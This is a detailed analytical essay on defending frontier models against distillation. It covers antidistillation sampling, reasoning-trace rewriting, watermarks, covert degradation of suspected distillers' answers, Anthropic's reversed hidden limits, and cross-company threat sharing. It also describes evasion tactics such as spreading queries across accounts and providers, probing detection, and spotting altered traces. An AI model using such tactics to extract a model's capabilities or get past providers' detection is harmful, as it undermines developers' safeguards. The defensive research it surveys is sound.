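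OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, suggests the opposite. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Those trained on exact reasoning traces still did better than those trained on summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning. A longer run might have closed the gap, but these tasks are much closer to what distillers want than school mathematics is.

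### Why differential privacy doesn't fit

Differential privacy protects single training records, whereas a distiller wants skills that the model learned from many records together.

Adding the noise to answers instead of during training creates a second problem, because each answer can reveal a little about the training data and, under the basic composition rule, the ε values of all the answers add up. Suppose a developer allows a total ε of 10. That is already a loose guarantee, since one record could make a result up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. If the developer expects a million queries and divides the total evenly, each answer gets an ε of 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001.

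One way to meet such a limit is to split the training data among many separate models, have them vote on the answer, and add noise to the vote counts. A single record can change only one model's vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. The standard method therefore adds noise with a typical size of 2/ε, or 200,000 votes here. Even if a developer trained 1,000 models and they all agreed, the noise would be so much larger than their vote count that the answer would be close to random.

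Another accounting method allows a larger ε per query, about 0.0015, if the developer accepts roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. The noise then comes to more than 1,300 votes, which is still too much for 1,000 models. That is the noise for a single vote, and a written answer would need a vote for every token.

Adding the noise once, during training, makes this calculation unnecessary because the guarantee then holds no matter how many questions people ask. However, it doesn't stop a distiller from copying the answers.

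### Choosing words that teach badly

A more direct approach is to look for wording that harms a student model trained on it. At most points in a text, a language model has several acceptable next tokens. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) biases the teacher's choice toward the tokens that would make a student worse.

The developer can't see the distiller's student, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on, say, mathematics, and saves a second copy with that change. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the developer compares the two copies:

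Δ(token) = [log p(token; θ + hg) − log p(token; θ)] / h

Here θ is the proxy's weights, g is the direction of change that makes the proxy worse, and h is a very small step. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, Δ is positive, and training on that token would make the proxy worse. The teacher samples each token with a probability proportional to exp(log p_teacher(token)/τ + λΔ(token)), where τ controls the usual randomness of its sampling and λ sets the strength of the defense.

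Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher would write "so" with a probability of 50 percent and "hence" with 40 percent. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "hence", the weight of "hence" rises from 0.40 to 0.40 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.66, while "so" stays at 0.50, so "hence" becomes the more likely word. A reader barely notices the change, but thousands of such choices shift a student in the same direction. The method requires two extra runs of the small proxy for every token.

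Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, so the proxy and student came from different model families. They could make the student less accurate than it was before distillation while the teacher still got 70 percent of its answers right. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent.

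In the sample texts, at a mild setting that leaves the teacher at 82 percent, a solution about a girl saving for a wallet reads almost normally, apart from an arithmetic slip and a stray reference to "Stingy Betty". At 71 percent, the reasoning for a problem about selling paintings consists largely of the word "fiber" and an apology that the model handles only XML-RPC requests, followed by a correct solution. Both a distiller and an ordinary customer whose account the developer had flagged by mistake would notice this immediately.

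### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma and colleagues let the teacher model write its solution normally, then had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite the reasoning while keeping the answer correct. To find a good instruction for the rewriter, they had another model propose candidates and trained three small proxy students on the resulting rewrites. They kept the instruction that lowered the students' scores most, which specified an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon".

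They compared this with antidistillation sampling, using the same 7-billion-weight teacher as Savani and colleagues. MATH is a set of competition problems that are harder than those in GSM8K. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Test and training data | Teacher | Llama-3.2-3B student | Qwen2.5-1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, unaltered | 88.8 | 57.7 | 74.9 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 63.6 | 19.6 | 30.5 |
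| GSM8K, trace rewriting | 91.6 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| MATH, unaltered | 64.8 | 15.4 | 44.2 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 59.4 | 8.8 | 23.8 |
| MATH, trace rewriting | 87.1 | 8.2 | 13.7 |

On GSM8K, rewriting the answers lowered the two students' scores by 49 and 61 percentage points. The teacher's scores rose, because the much larger rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. A frontier developer can't expect that gain, since it has no stronger model to do the rewriting. Ma and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using gpt-oss-120b as both teacher and rewriter. The teacher's score fell from 93.5 to 93.3 percent, while the Llama student's still dropped sharply, from 54.5 to 19.9.

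Rewriting's advantage over antidistillation sampling disappears in some subjects. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rewriting lowered the Llama student's score by 13.0 points. Antidistillation sampling lowered it by 14.6 points and the teacher's score by only 1.8.

Training on rewritten traces also hurt more capable students. Qwen3-4B solved 95.3 percent of the GSM8K problems before any distillation, but only 43.9 percent after training on rewritten traces. Some of that drop could come from retraining a good model on a mediocre teacher's work. However, a third defense, which retrains the teacher's final layer, lowered the same student's score by only 6.6 points, so most of the loss probably comes from the rewriting. A distiller would be unlikely to release such a student. It would run a benchmark, see that the new data had made the model much worse, and look for the cause. The developer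 would have wasted some of the distiller's time and money, but also alerted it to a problem with the data.

The distiller might not have to wait that long to detect the rewriting. Ma and colleagues had another model grade the traces for coherence, naturalness and readability. The rewritten traces averaged 3.83 out of 5, close to the originals' 4.01, while those from antidistillation sampling averaged 2.71. The rewriting is well hidden by that measure, but it also raised perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, from 2.33 to 3.79. With 100 traces of each kind, that difference would be more than ten times its margin of chance error. A distiller with some older, unaltered traces could run this check in minutes.

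The same experiments suggest that style changes alone do little to make answers worse training data. When the researchers told the teacher to write in the obscure style from the start, without a rewriter, the students scored within about 3 points of normal. The teacher may not have followed the instruction, as small reasoning models often don't. Even so, a developer can't expect much from adding a line about style to its model's instructions. Ma and colleagues also judge that a milder reformulation by Ding, Cui and colleagues has a limited effect on students. It removes the model's self-talk and puts each conclusion before its reasoning, and is one of the closest published tests of presenting correct answers differently.

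### Can a distiller repair the data?

A distiller that suspects tampering can try to clean its data. Ma and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training, and the Llama student scored slightly lower on GSM8K, at 6.3 percent instead of 8.6. Giving more weight to the key steps in each trace didn't help either. But their paraphraser was a small tool from 2021, and they did not test the obvious countermeasure of having a capable modern model put the obscure prose back into plain language. Such a model would have most of what it needs, because the rewritten trace is supposed to keep the meaning of the original.

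Wrong steps are a poor alternative for the developer, because student models still learn well from them. Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a student with 32 billion weights on about 17,000 long reasoning traces. When the traces ended in wrong answers, the student's accuracy was only 3.2 percentage points lower than with correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered accuracy far more. They attribute this to the student mainly learning the structure of the reasoning, such as when to check a result or try another approach. Adding errors to the answers would therefore hurt a wrongly flagged customer much more than it would hurt a distiller.

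Li's result also makes the losses from trace rewriting look surprisingly large, since the rewriter was supposed to preserve the logic. Dense prose may blur the boundaries between steps that a student needs to imitate. Small students may also be easier to confuse than one with 32 billion weights, but nobody has tested this by training a student of that size on rewritten traces.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious threat to these defenses than cleaning. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent of its normal value. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, and the student had 0.5 billion. Immediately after distillation, the defense seemed to work, because students trained on altered data did worse. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had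 almost caught up with the one trained on clean data. They also did better than a student that had skipped distillation, so the altered data had still helped them. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher's answers nearly useless to anyone.

Distillation seems to help by widening the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally. A student that solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts will nearly always fail it when a test allows one attempt. But in 50 attempts it has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent chance of solving it at least once, and reinforcement learning can then make success more common. An alteration that lowers the student's test score but leaves those occasional successes only delays the distiller.

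Trace rewriting might withstand this better than antidistillation sampling did, but Ma and colleagues tested their student models only after imitation and left other kinds of distillation to future work. Their results show how much rewriting harms a distiller that stops after imitation, and the companies the agencies named have little reason to stop there.

However, this kind of reinforcement learning needs an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which exists for mathematics and much programming but not for contracts or short stories. NSA, CISA and FBI list legal work and creative writing among the skills that DeepSeek distilled. A distiller would find it harder to repair a student in those areas, so alterations might last longer there. They would also be harder to detect without an answer key. So far, the research has concentrated on subjects with clear right answers.

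### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can also add a watermark to its answers, a hidden pattern that identifies a text's source, so that it can later prove who trained on them. Most text watermarks slightly favor certain words, and software can detect the excess in the text. A watermark can prove distillation only if the pattern passes into the student model, the one trained on the answers, and the developer can find it in that model's replies to questions.

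In the version Ma and colleagues tested, the rewriter inserts a meaningless statement such as "x137 = 666" into a tenth of the reasoning traces, and a student model trained on them learns the association. To check a suspect model, the developer asks it several times to complete "x137 =". A model that replies "666" has very probably learned from the marked traces, because there is no other reason to connect the two.

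With 20 test questions, this method identified three student models trained on marked traces, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, in 99 to 100 percent of trials. It wrongly flagged other models in at most 2 percent. Five questions were enough for two of the students but identified Llama-3.2-3B only 55 percent of the time. An older method that replaces words with chosen synonyms also identified nearly every model trained on marked traces, but with five questions it wrongly flagged other models in 76 to 80 percent of trials, which makes it useless as proof. A developer could further reduce the risk of a false accusation by planting several marks. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of appearing by accident, the chance of three appearing together is 0.02³, or 8 in a million.

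Student models trained on watermarked traces scored within 1.2 points of those trained on clean ones, so the watermark doesn't prevent distillation. But finding it in a company's finished model shows that the model was trained on the developer's answers, whereas the developer's logs show only that accounts linked to the company collected them. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so a US developer could test for the watermark without opening an account.

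Finding a mark in a company's model still wouldn't show how the company got the data. People post chatbot conversations online, and transfer stations sell them, so a model could pick up a mark even if its developer never queried the teacher model. Using a different mark for each suspected group of accounts would help narrow down the source. If a mark given only to one pool of 300 accounts turned up in a model, chance and public data would be poor explanations.

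Removing the mark is hard for a distiller that doesn't know what it looks like. Ma and colleagues tried deleting the three tokens around every equals sign, but this also destroyed the mathematics and lowered the largest student's score by more than 50 points. Paraphrasing the traces lowered the students' scores by 27 to 37 points, and the mark remained detectable. But a distiller that has read their paper would know to look for equations unrelated to the problem, and a good language model could probably find many of them. The researchers did not test this, or whether the mark remains after long reinforcement learning.

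### How far the evidence reaches

The largest student trained on rewritten traces had 8 billion weights, and the training sets for GSM8K and MATH contained about 5,000 problems each. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, and the campaigns against Claude involved millions of exchanges. The alterations might affect large students less, because they start with more knowledge, or more, because they learn more from each example. Ma and colleagues saw signs that larger students are affected more, but their students had only 1 to 8 billion weights, which is a weak basis for predicting the effect at a trillion.

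Both research methods also change the reasoning trace, which most US developers already hide. They could protect a summary, or a trace that a distiller has tricked the model into revealing. They do much less to protect the finished work that customers see. A distiller who asks for a program can test it, so the developer has to either supply one that works, which is good training data, or let the tests expose the alteration. Javaheri and colleagues make the same point about a mathematical proof, where leaving out steps makes the proof less useful to a distiller but also to a researcher.

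Of the agencies' five suggestions, giving shallower reasoning has the best evidence, including a test with a recent Claude model on real software problems. Its main weakness is that the student model may recover part of the lost performance with further training. Changing the line of reasoning or the style can work in principle, as trace rewriting shows in small models, but only after a search for wording that makes the student worse. The evidence doesn't support simply asking the model to write differently. Switching to a weaker model is easy to detect, and the weaker model may teach a small student just as well. Differential privacy has no useful role here.

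The developer can alter answers more heavily if only suspected distillers receive them. Javaheri and colleagues dismiss antidistillation sampling partly because, they argue, no company would accept a teacher that is 10 percent less accurate, but that objection depends on every customer getting the altered answers. With a targeted defense, the loss of accuracy matters mainly because it reveals the alteration and because some of the targets will be honest customers.

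A developer may do better to refuse questions on a narrow, dangerous subject than to alter the answers. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case in which a rival company wanted to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its model's hacking skills. Anthropic's safeguards already stopped Fable 5 from answering such questions, and they reportedly foiled the attempt.

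## Should suspected users be told that their answers are altered?

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to alter the answers they give users suspected of distillation, without telling those users. According to SecureWorld, the agencies make an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom developers should tell about the changes.

The agencies' summary doesn't make clear whether the advice covers every suspected distiller or only high-confidence cases. Reports also differ on whether it applies to single requests (Hsiao) or whole accounts (SecureWorld and Paganini). An innocent customer gets worse answers to everything if the developer flags the whole account, but only to the requests that look suspicious if it judges each one separately.

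### Why the agencies want secrecy

The agencies want to keep a distiller from switching routes, as it would after a refusal. A distiller that doesn't notice the altered answers may train a model on this poor data before discovering the problem, losing weeks as well as money. Meanwhile, the developer can keep watching the accounts.

Open refusals also help a distiller learn how the developer's detection works. Suppose a distiller has 16 ways of wording a request and wants to know which ones the developer catches. If the developer refuses openly and consistently, the distiller can find out by sending each wording once from a fresh account. Detection is harder to test if the developer silently switches to a model that solves 80 percent of hard problems instead of 90, because both models get some answers wrong. The distiller would need about 130 problems with known answers per wording, or roughly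 2,100 in all, to keep the risks of missing a switch and of wrongly inferring one at 5 percent each.

Secrecy multiplies the number of requests this probing takes by about 130, to 2,100, which is still very few for a company that sends millions. Secrecy therefore gives the developer some time, and how much depends mostly on how often the operator tests.

By publishing their advice, the agencies also alerted distillers to look for altered answers. But this also helps developers, because a distiller that knows some answers may be altered, but not which, has to check the data from all its accounts, including those the developer has never suspected. A developer could get some of this benefit by announcing that it sometimes alters answers but never telling individual users when it does.

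### Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in June 2026, three months before the advisory, though not for distillation. It appeared in the 319-page system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Anthropic wanted to limit Claude's help with building frontier language models, including work on specialized chips and on systems that train a model across many computers. Claude would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would secretly change the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activations, or use a slightly retrained version.

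Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations used Claude as much as the average customer, about 30 percent or more of their requests would be affected, which could spoil much of a customer's work.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics felt a tool should either do what users ask or tell them that it won't. Anthropic gave way on 10 June, according to a second Fortune article (2026), agreeing to send flagged requests visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and to give API customers a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told WIRED, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in a follow-up post.

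This reaction is imperfect evidence about distillation because some of the anger was about the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic should stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether. The limits also covered subjects that many honest researchers work on.

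Still, Anthropic had defended the limits much as the agencies defend secretly altering answers, as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It had also made the policy public, but that did not satisfy people who wanted to know whether it applied to them. According to the same passage in the system card, Anthropic's interventions against distillation attempts were visible to users, unlike these limits. Anthropic had therefore already chosen openness for distillation when the agencies recommended secrecy.

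### Customers flagged by mistake

The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers "with no way to know". Suppose a small law firm gives a model 400 contracts, one after another, and asks which ones the other side can cancel early. The developer mistakes this for an attempt to distill legal skills and makes the model's reasoning shallower, so the model misses a clause. The firm relies on the answer because it doesn't know about the change. If it knew, it could reread the contracts or use another company's model.

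Developers can harm honest customers even if they alter answers only when they have high confidence. If a developer acts on 20,000 accounts and is right about 99 percent of them, it harms 200 honest customers. Some people would accept that harm to disrupt the other 19,800 accounts. But the developer may have overestimated the 99 percent figure, since a test that sounds very accurate can flag more honest accounts than distillers.

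Secrecy makes such a mistake harder to discover. If a developer openly bans 20,000 accounts and finds that 1,000 appeals are justified, it learns that at most 95 percent of the bans were correct. Honest customers whose answers are secretly altered don't know they have anything to appeal, so the developer receives almost no appeals from them. Staff could review a random sample of the accounts, but they would rely on much the same records that misled the classifier. The developer therefore can't keep the alterations secret and also measure well the error rate on which the high-confidence standard depends. This seems a stronger objection than the number of mistakes alone.

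Honest customers are also less likely than distillers to notice that their answers have been altered. The law firm could run the same 130 test problems as the operator, but it has no reason to. A large distiller has software that routinely checks quality. The operator might move to a new account within a day, while the firm might receive weaker answers for months.

SecureWorld raises the wider problem that any heavy user might now wonder whether a developer is secretly downgrading their answers. Paganini thinks companies whose employees share accounts are especially likely to be wrongly flagged. The high-confidence reply is stronger here, because if developers alter answers for very few honest accounts, a poor answer is far more likely to be an ordinary mistake by the model, and most heavy users have little reason to worry. But users have to trust the developer that the number is small, and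 none of the companies has published how many accounts it treats this way.

### The exception for researchers and evaluators

An outside evaluator who isn't told could publish results for the wrong model. Suppose a research group gives a new model 500 hacking tasks to find out how dangerous it is. The model would solve 300, but the developer mistakes the test for distillation and silently switches the group to a weaker model, which solves 220. The group then reports that the new model is less dangerous than it is.

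Requiring high confidence protects evaluators less than it protects most customers, because running a benchmark looks much like distillation, as Khilar's simulations showed. A developer could be very confident that a team running a benchmark was distilling and still be wrong.

The exception would fix this if developers could recognize the evaluators. But an evaluator that tests through an ordinary account, to see what customers get, would have to identify itself first. The developer could then treat that account differently, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Distillers also have a reason to pose as researchers, and Anthropic has already seen them exploit its security research programs. Developers would therefore need to check credentials, and an established institute would pass that check more easily than a graduate student working alone.

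Evaluators also need access to the unaltered model. If they were only told that their answers are altered, they would know that their results are invalid but still have no valid ones. As a possible compromise, an evaluator could test anonymously, then identify itself before publishing. The developer would then disclose whether it had altered any of the answers, and the evaluator could repeat the affected tests.

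### What distillers learn from open measures

The main alternatives are to refuse the request openly, answer with a weaker model and tell the user, or ban the account and allow an appeal.

| Response | What the distiller learns | What a wrongly flagged customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible refusal | Which request failed, so it can try another wording | Rephrase, complain or use another model |
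| Weaker model with a notice | Which answers to throw away | Check the answer or use another model |
| Ban with an appeal | That it has lost the account, but not necessarily why | Appeal, without service in the meantime |
| Secret alteration | Nothing until its quality checks find the change | Nothing, unless the customer happens to notice |

Visible refusals give a distiller the quickest feedback, but Anthropic's results suggest that refusals can still work when the developer also punishes repeated attempts. No comparable results exist for secretly altering answers in a live service.

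Telling customers that a weaker model answered is better for them, since they still get something they can use, but it does little to spoil a distiller's training data. If the API marks each affected answer, the distiller's software can discard those answers automatically. The distiller loses only what it paid for them, and a weaker model's correct answers may still be worth keeping.

A ban reveals less if the developer delays it, because the operator can't easily tell which of several thousand requests caused it. On its content moderation page, OpenAI says that it "may notify" users of enforcement "with details and reasons", but doesn't promise to. It also says that users can appeal. The details can be sparse. In the thread *Working hard to undersanding working of api, openai blocks your access* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a notice that cites "ongoing activity" and gives only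 the word "Distillation" as the violation. That helps an honest customer write an appeal, but not rebut any particular evidence.

Another user, who posted *Account Deactivated for "Distillation"*, appealed a ban and said they had used the account for research, learning, drafting documents and help with code. Someone distilling a model might say the same, so such posts can't show how often OpenAI makes mistakes.

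A third post, *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, better illustrates the value of notice. The writer's company used OpenAI's models to produce reports from a database and analyze marketing images. About a week before the ban, it had noticed $100 of unexpected use and replaced its API key. Once the company knew the reason for the ban, it could suggest the unexpected use as the cause. OpenAI asks for this kind of information in appeals, including the dates of any suspected compromise and details of unauthorized charges. If OpenAI had silently weakened the answers instead, the company would have had no reason to connect them with the unexpected use.

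But the writer also says that the appeal got no response and that OpenAI banned a second account for "Recidivism". For a company whose product depends on the model, losing access is much worse than getting slightly weaker answers. An open ban is fairer than secret alteration only if the developer reads appeals promptly and restores accounts it banned by mistake.

Google has said the least about notice, and its February report leaves the question open.

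A developer could also keep the alterations secret for a short, fixed period. It might alter answers for three days while it traces the other accounts in a pool, then ban them all, explain why, and offer an appeal and a refund. This would preserve much of the surprise that the agencies want and limit how long an honest customer relies on altered answers. The developer could also learn from the appeals how often it was wrong. It would need to tell honest customers which answers it had altered, since a law firm, for example, may already have acted on one.

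### The untested legal question

Secret alteration is untested under US law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which can include leaving out a fact that matters to customers. A customer who paid for one model and was secretly given a weaker one might argue that the developer violated the Act. The developer could answer that its terms forbid distillation and, if they are written broadly enough, allow it to limit the service, but this defense would be weaker against a customer who broke no rules than against a distiller.

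The agencies' advice is voluntary, so a developer couldn't claim that the government had required it to deceive anyone. Stating explicitly in its terms that it may alter answers would probably strengthen the developer's position in court, but the reaction to Fable 5's system card suggests that many customers would still object to the practice.

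## Can competing companies share what they detect?

A developer can detect distillation and alter answers on its own, but sharing intelligence, the advisory's third immediate action, requires help from its rivals and the companies that resell its models. NSA, CISA and FBI ask for this because distillers spread their work over several providers and platforms "to avoid single-point detection".

### One campaign seen by three companies

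Suppose a distiller wants 180,000 solved programming problems in a month. It opens 20 accounts with the model's developer, 20 with a cloud provider that hosts the model, and 20 with an aggregator. Each account sends 100 questions a day, so each company sees 2,000 a day, about what a small software firm might send.

Each company also notices something odd that could have an innocent explanation. The developer sees variations of one prompt. The cloud provider sees 20 accounts opened in different names within an hour. The aggregator receives the same test question from all 20 accounts every morning, perhaps because someone is checking the quality of the answers.

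If one such group in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and each oddity is 30 times as likely for a distiller as for an honest customer, then each company alone has odds of 30 to 999, or a probability of about 3 percent. That is far too low to justify a ban. But the accounts at all three companies connect from the same small block of internet addresses. Once the companies know the accounts belong to one operator, they can combine their evidence by multiplying the three factors of 30. The odds become 30³ to 999, or about 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96 percent.

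The shared addresses show only that the accounts belong together. An honest startup comparing three suppliers would produce the same match, so the companies still need the other evidence.

Sharing also makes a ban more effective. If the developer bans its 20 accounts and tells nobody, the operator's software moves their work to the other 40, which then each send 150 questions a day instead of 100.

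### What companies could exchange

| Information | How it helps | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | Links accounts at different companies | Honest customers who use the same network |
| Payment patterns | Shows one payer behind many names | Card details and identities |
| Account links, such as email domains and phone numbers | Connects banned accounts with their replacements | Personal data, or a list of a rival's customers |
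| Prompt patterns | Identifies a distiller's template wherever it appears | Confidential text, or prompts a business spent months developing |
| Detection methods | Helps others find campaigns nobody has seen before | The developer's trade secrets, and a guide to evasion if they leak |

Most of the risk comes from mistakes. Sharing a template that a distiller wrote exposes no secret worth protecting. But if a developer mistakes an insurer for a distiller and shares its prompts, a competing developer receives confidential material about the insurer's claims. The insurer may also lose access at all three companies because of one company's error.

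Companies can compare some of this information without handing it over, but replacing each address with a hash, a scrambled code that nobody can calculate backwards, isn't enough. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type, so the recipient could hash every one in minutes and look up the codes.

A better method is private set intersection. The developer and the cloud provider each pick a secret number, a and b respectively. The developer converts each address x into a large number h(x) and sends h(x)^a, modulo a large prime. The cloud provider raises that to the power b. They process the cloud provider's list the same way in the opposite order. Since (h(x)^a)^b = (h(x)^b)^a, an address on both lists gives the same final number, and neither company can read the other's remaining entries. This works for addresses and card numbers but not for reworded prompts,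 which don't match exactly.

The exchange also has to be fast. Developers ban accounts and operators replace them within hours, so a weekly list would include many accounts that no longer exist.

### The sharing that already happens

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation attempts. They had founded the Forum with Microsoft in 2023. SecureWorld understated these arrangements when it wrote, the day after the advisory, that rival AI laboratories had no established mechanism for sharing what they detect.

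Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the arrangement. Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April that AI companies share "some information" about distillation and other threats, but the testimony cited the Bloomberg report, so it doesn't independently confirm it. Anthropic provided better evidence in February, when it said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers.

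The Frontier Model Forum's public work is more general. Its February 2026 issue brief describes distillers' methods and the skills they seek, such as coding with tools and interpreting images. The Forum says it wants to help the industry develop shared norms. A small developer could use the brief to decide what to look for, but the brief contains no addresses or account details that would identify a particular operator.

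Sharing through the Forum could also cover some cloud records, since its members include Google, Microsoft and, since 2024, Amazon, which run three of the largest US clouds. However, membership doesn't require them to share their cloud customers' records with other members. Aggregators are harder to include because the Forum is for companies that develop frontier models, and many aggregators only sell access to other companies' models.

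The September advisory partly fulfills the White House's promise in NSTM-4 to tell US companies about foreign distillation attempts. But the agencies cleared it for unrestricted distribution, which means distillers can read it too, so details of an ongoing campaign need to be shared through a private channel.

Toner describes small, voluntary programs at NSA's AI Security Center and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that could provide one. Toner wants to expand them, and asks the Department of Justice to ensure that delays in security clearances don't keep AI companies' staff from seeing relevant intelligence. Money may be another limit. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share intelligence on hackers. He says CISA is issuing fewer alerts because it has less staff and funding, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in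 Senate stalemate* (2026).

The agencies want allied nations to take part too. The State Department had already told its diplomats to raise distillation with their host governments, according to a Reuters report cited by Uren. Uren compares the White House's promises to earlier measures that failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. The comparison is a little unfair to information sharing, because a tip about a live proxy network lets a developer close accounts the same day, even if Beijing does not change its policy.

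Since the advisory, Anthropic has publicly urged other providers to build defenses like its own, but they can't learn from such an appeal which accounts to look at.

### Why lawyers are cautious

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing technical details of an attack rarely does this, and in 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

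Sharing information about distillation is a harder case than banks sharing a hacker's address, because the people AI companies want to exclude are often their competitors. If the leading developers exchange the names of customers who are training rival models, they could end up deciding together who can build one.

Some of those rivals are American. Sokhansanj (2026) recounts in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and said AI companies generally distill one another. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had compared records and then all cut off xAI in the same week, xAI could have called it a boycott.

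Toner heard in private conversations that AI companies' lawyers advise them to limit coordination for fear of antitrust liability. Toner asks the Department of Justice to state that companies may coordinate against distillation and other misuse. Sokhansanj favors such guidance or a narrow antitrust exemption, but opposes giving developers new property rights in their models' answers because those rights could keep legitimate open models out of the market. An exemption limited to coordination against false identities, proxy networks and attempts to evade bans would address much of this concern, particularly if each company still decided for itself whom to ban.

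Privacy law is a separate obstacle, and its restrictions depend on what the companies share. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services may disclose the contents of customers' messages. A service may disclose them to protect its own rights or property, but that exception doesn't clearly cover protecting a rival's. Courts have not settled how the Act applies to chatbots. The Act is less strict about sharing other customer records, such as addresses and payment details, with another company. European data protection law usually treats even these records as personal data, so a developer with European customers needs a legal basis for sharing them. Many business customers also have contracts that keep their prompts confidential.

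### The law that protects companies sharing threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with each other or the federal government, as Roll Call explains. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The Act does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists.

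It is less certain that the Act covers distillation. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. It excludes an action that only violates consumer terms of service. Someone who subscribes under their own name and trains a model on the answers has arguably only violated those terms. Using stolen API keys or extracting hidden reasoning fits the definition more easily.

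Sokhansanj describes a similar distinction under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, an ordinary breach of terms has generally not created liability, but using false accounts or proxies to get around a ban might. Evidence of deception is therefore the safest kind to share, and among the most useful for linking accounts. An algebra prompt from a customer who used a real name and payment card is riskier to share and less useful for linking accounts.

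Daniel thinks the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI, but wants Congress to add distillation explicitly, according to Roll Call. The Act first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions in government funding bills. It has lapsed twice and is due to expire again on 11 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

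The Act has support from both parties. Senator Gary Peters has sponsored two bills to extend it through fiscal year 2035, and the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved another. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has refused to allow a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. In November, groups representing banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to renew the protections through the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They cited AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

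Daniel has not seen much change in how existing partners share information, but says the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. AI developers are more like the new organizations, because their arrangement for sharing information about distillation was only months old when the agencies asked them to expand it. A cautious lawyer has good reason to delay a new program if its legal protection might disappear within days.

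### Why a reseller might not want to know

Legal protection wouldn't oblige an aggregator to share anything. An aggregator that keeps 5 percent of what customers spend could lose $20,000 a month by reporting a distiller who spends $400,000 a month, while the distillation mostly harms the model's developer. Other customers may have chosen the aggregator because it passes on so little information about them. A transfer station has even less reason to cooperate, since people pay it to hide where requests come from.

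Developers can require aggregators to cooperate as a condition of access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs already have a field in which a business can give each of its users a scrambled identifier. If aggregators had to fill it in honestly, a developer could see that 50,000 requests came from one customer without learning that customer's name. But a distiller could still register with the aggregator under 20 names, and a large aggregator that disliked the condition could steer its customers toward another developer's models.

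Developers also have mixed incentives. If Anthropic's defenses drive a distiller to Gemini, a warning from Anthropic mainly helps Google. A company might prefer to receive other companies' warnings and send few of its own. The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with this by requiring its members, many of them direct competitors, to contribute intelligence in order to receive it. AI developers could adopt the same rule.

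### Toner's case for broader defenses

Toner supports sharing partly because it also helps against other threats to US AI companies' secrets, which the testimony discusses alongside distillation. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026, a court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking confidential material from Google, much of it about AI chips. Shortly before the hearing, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading laboratories. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, which distillation can't provide.

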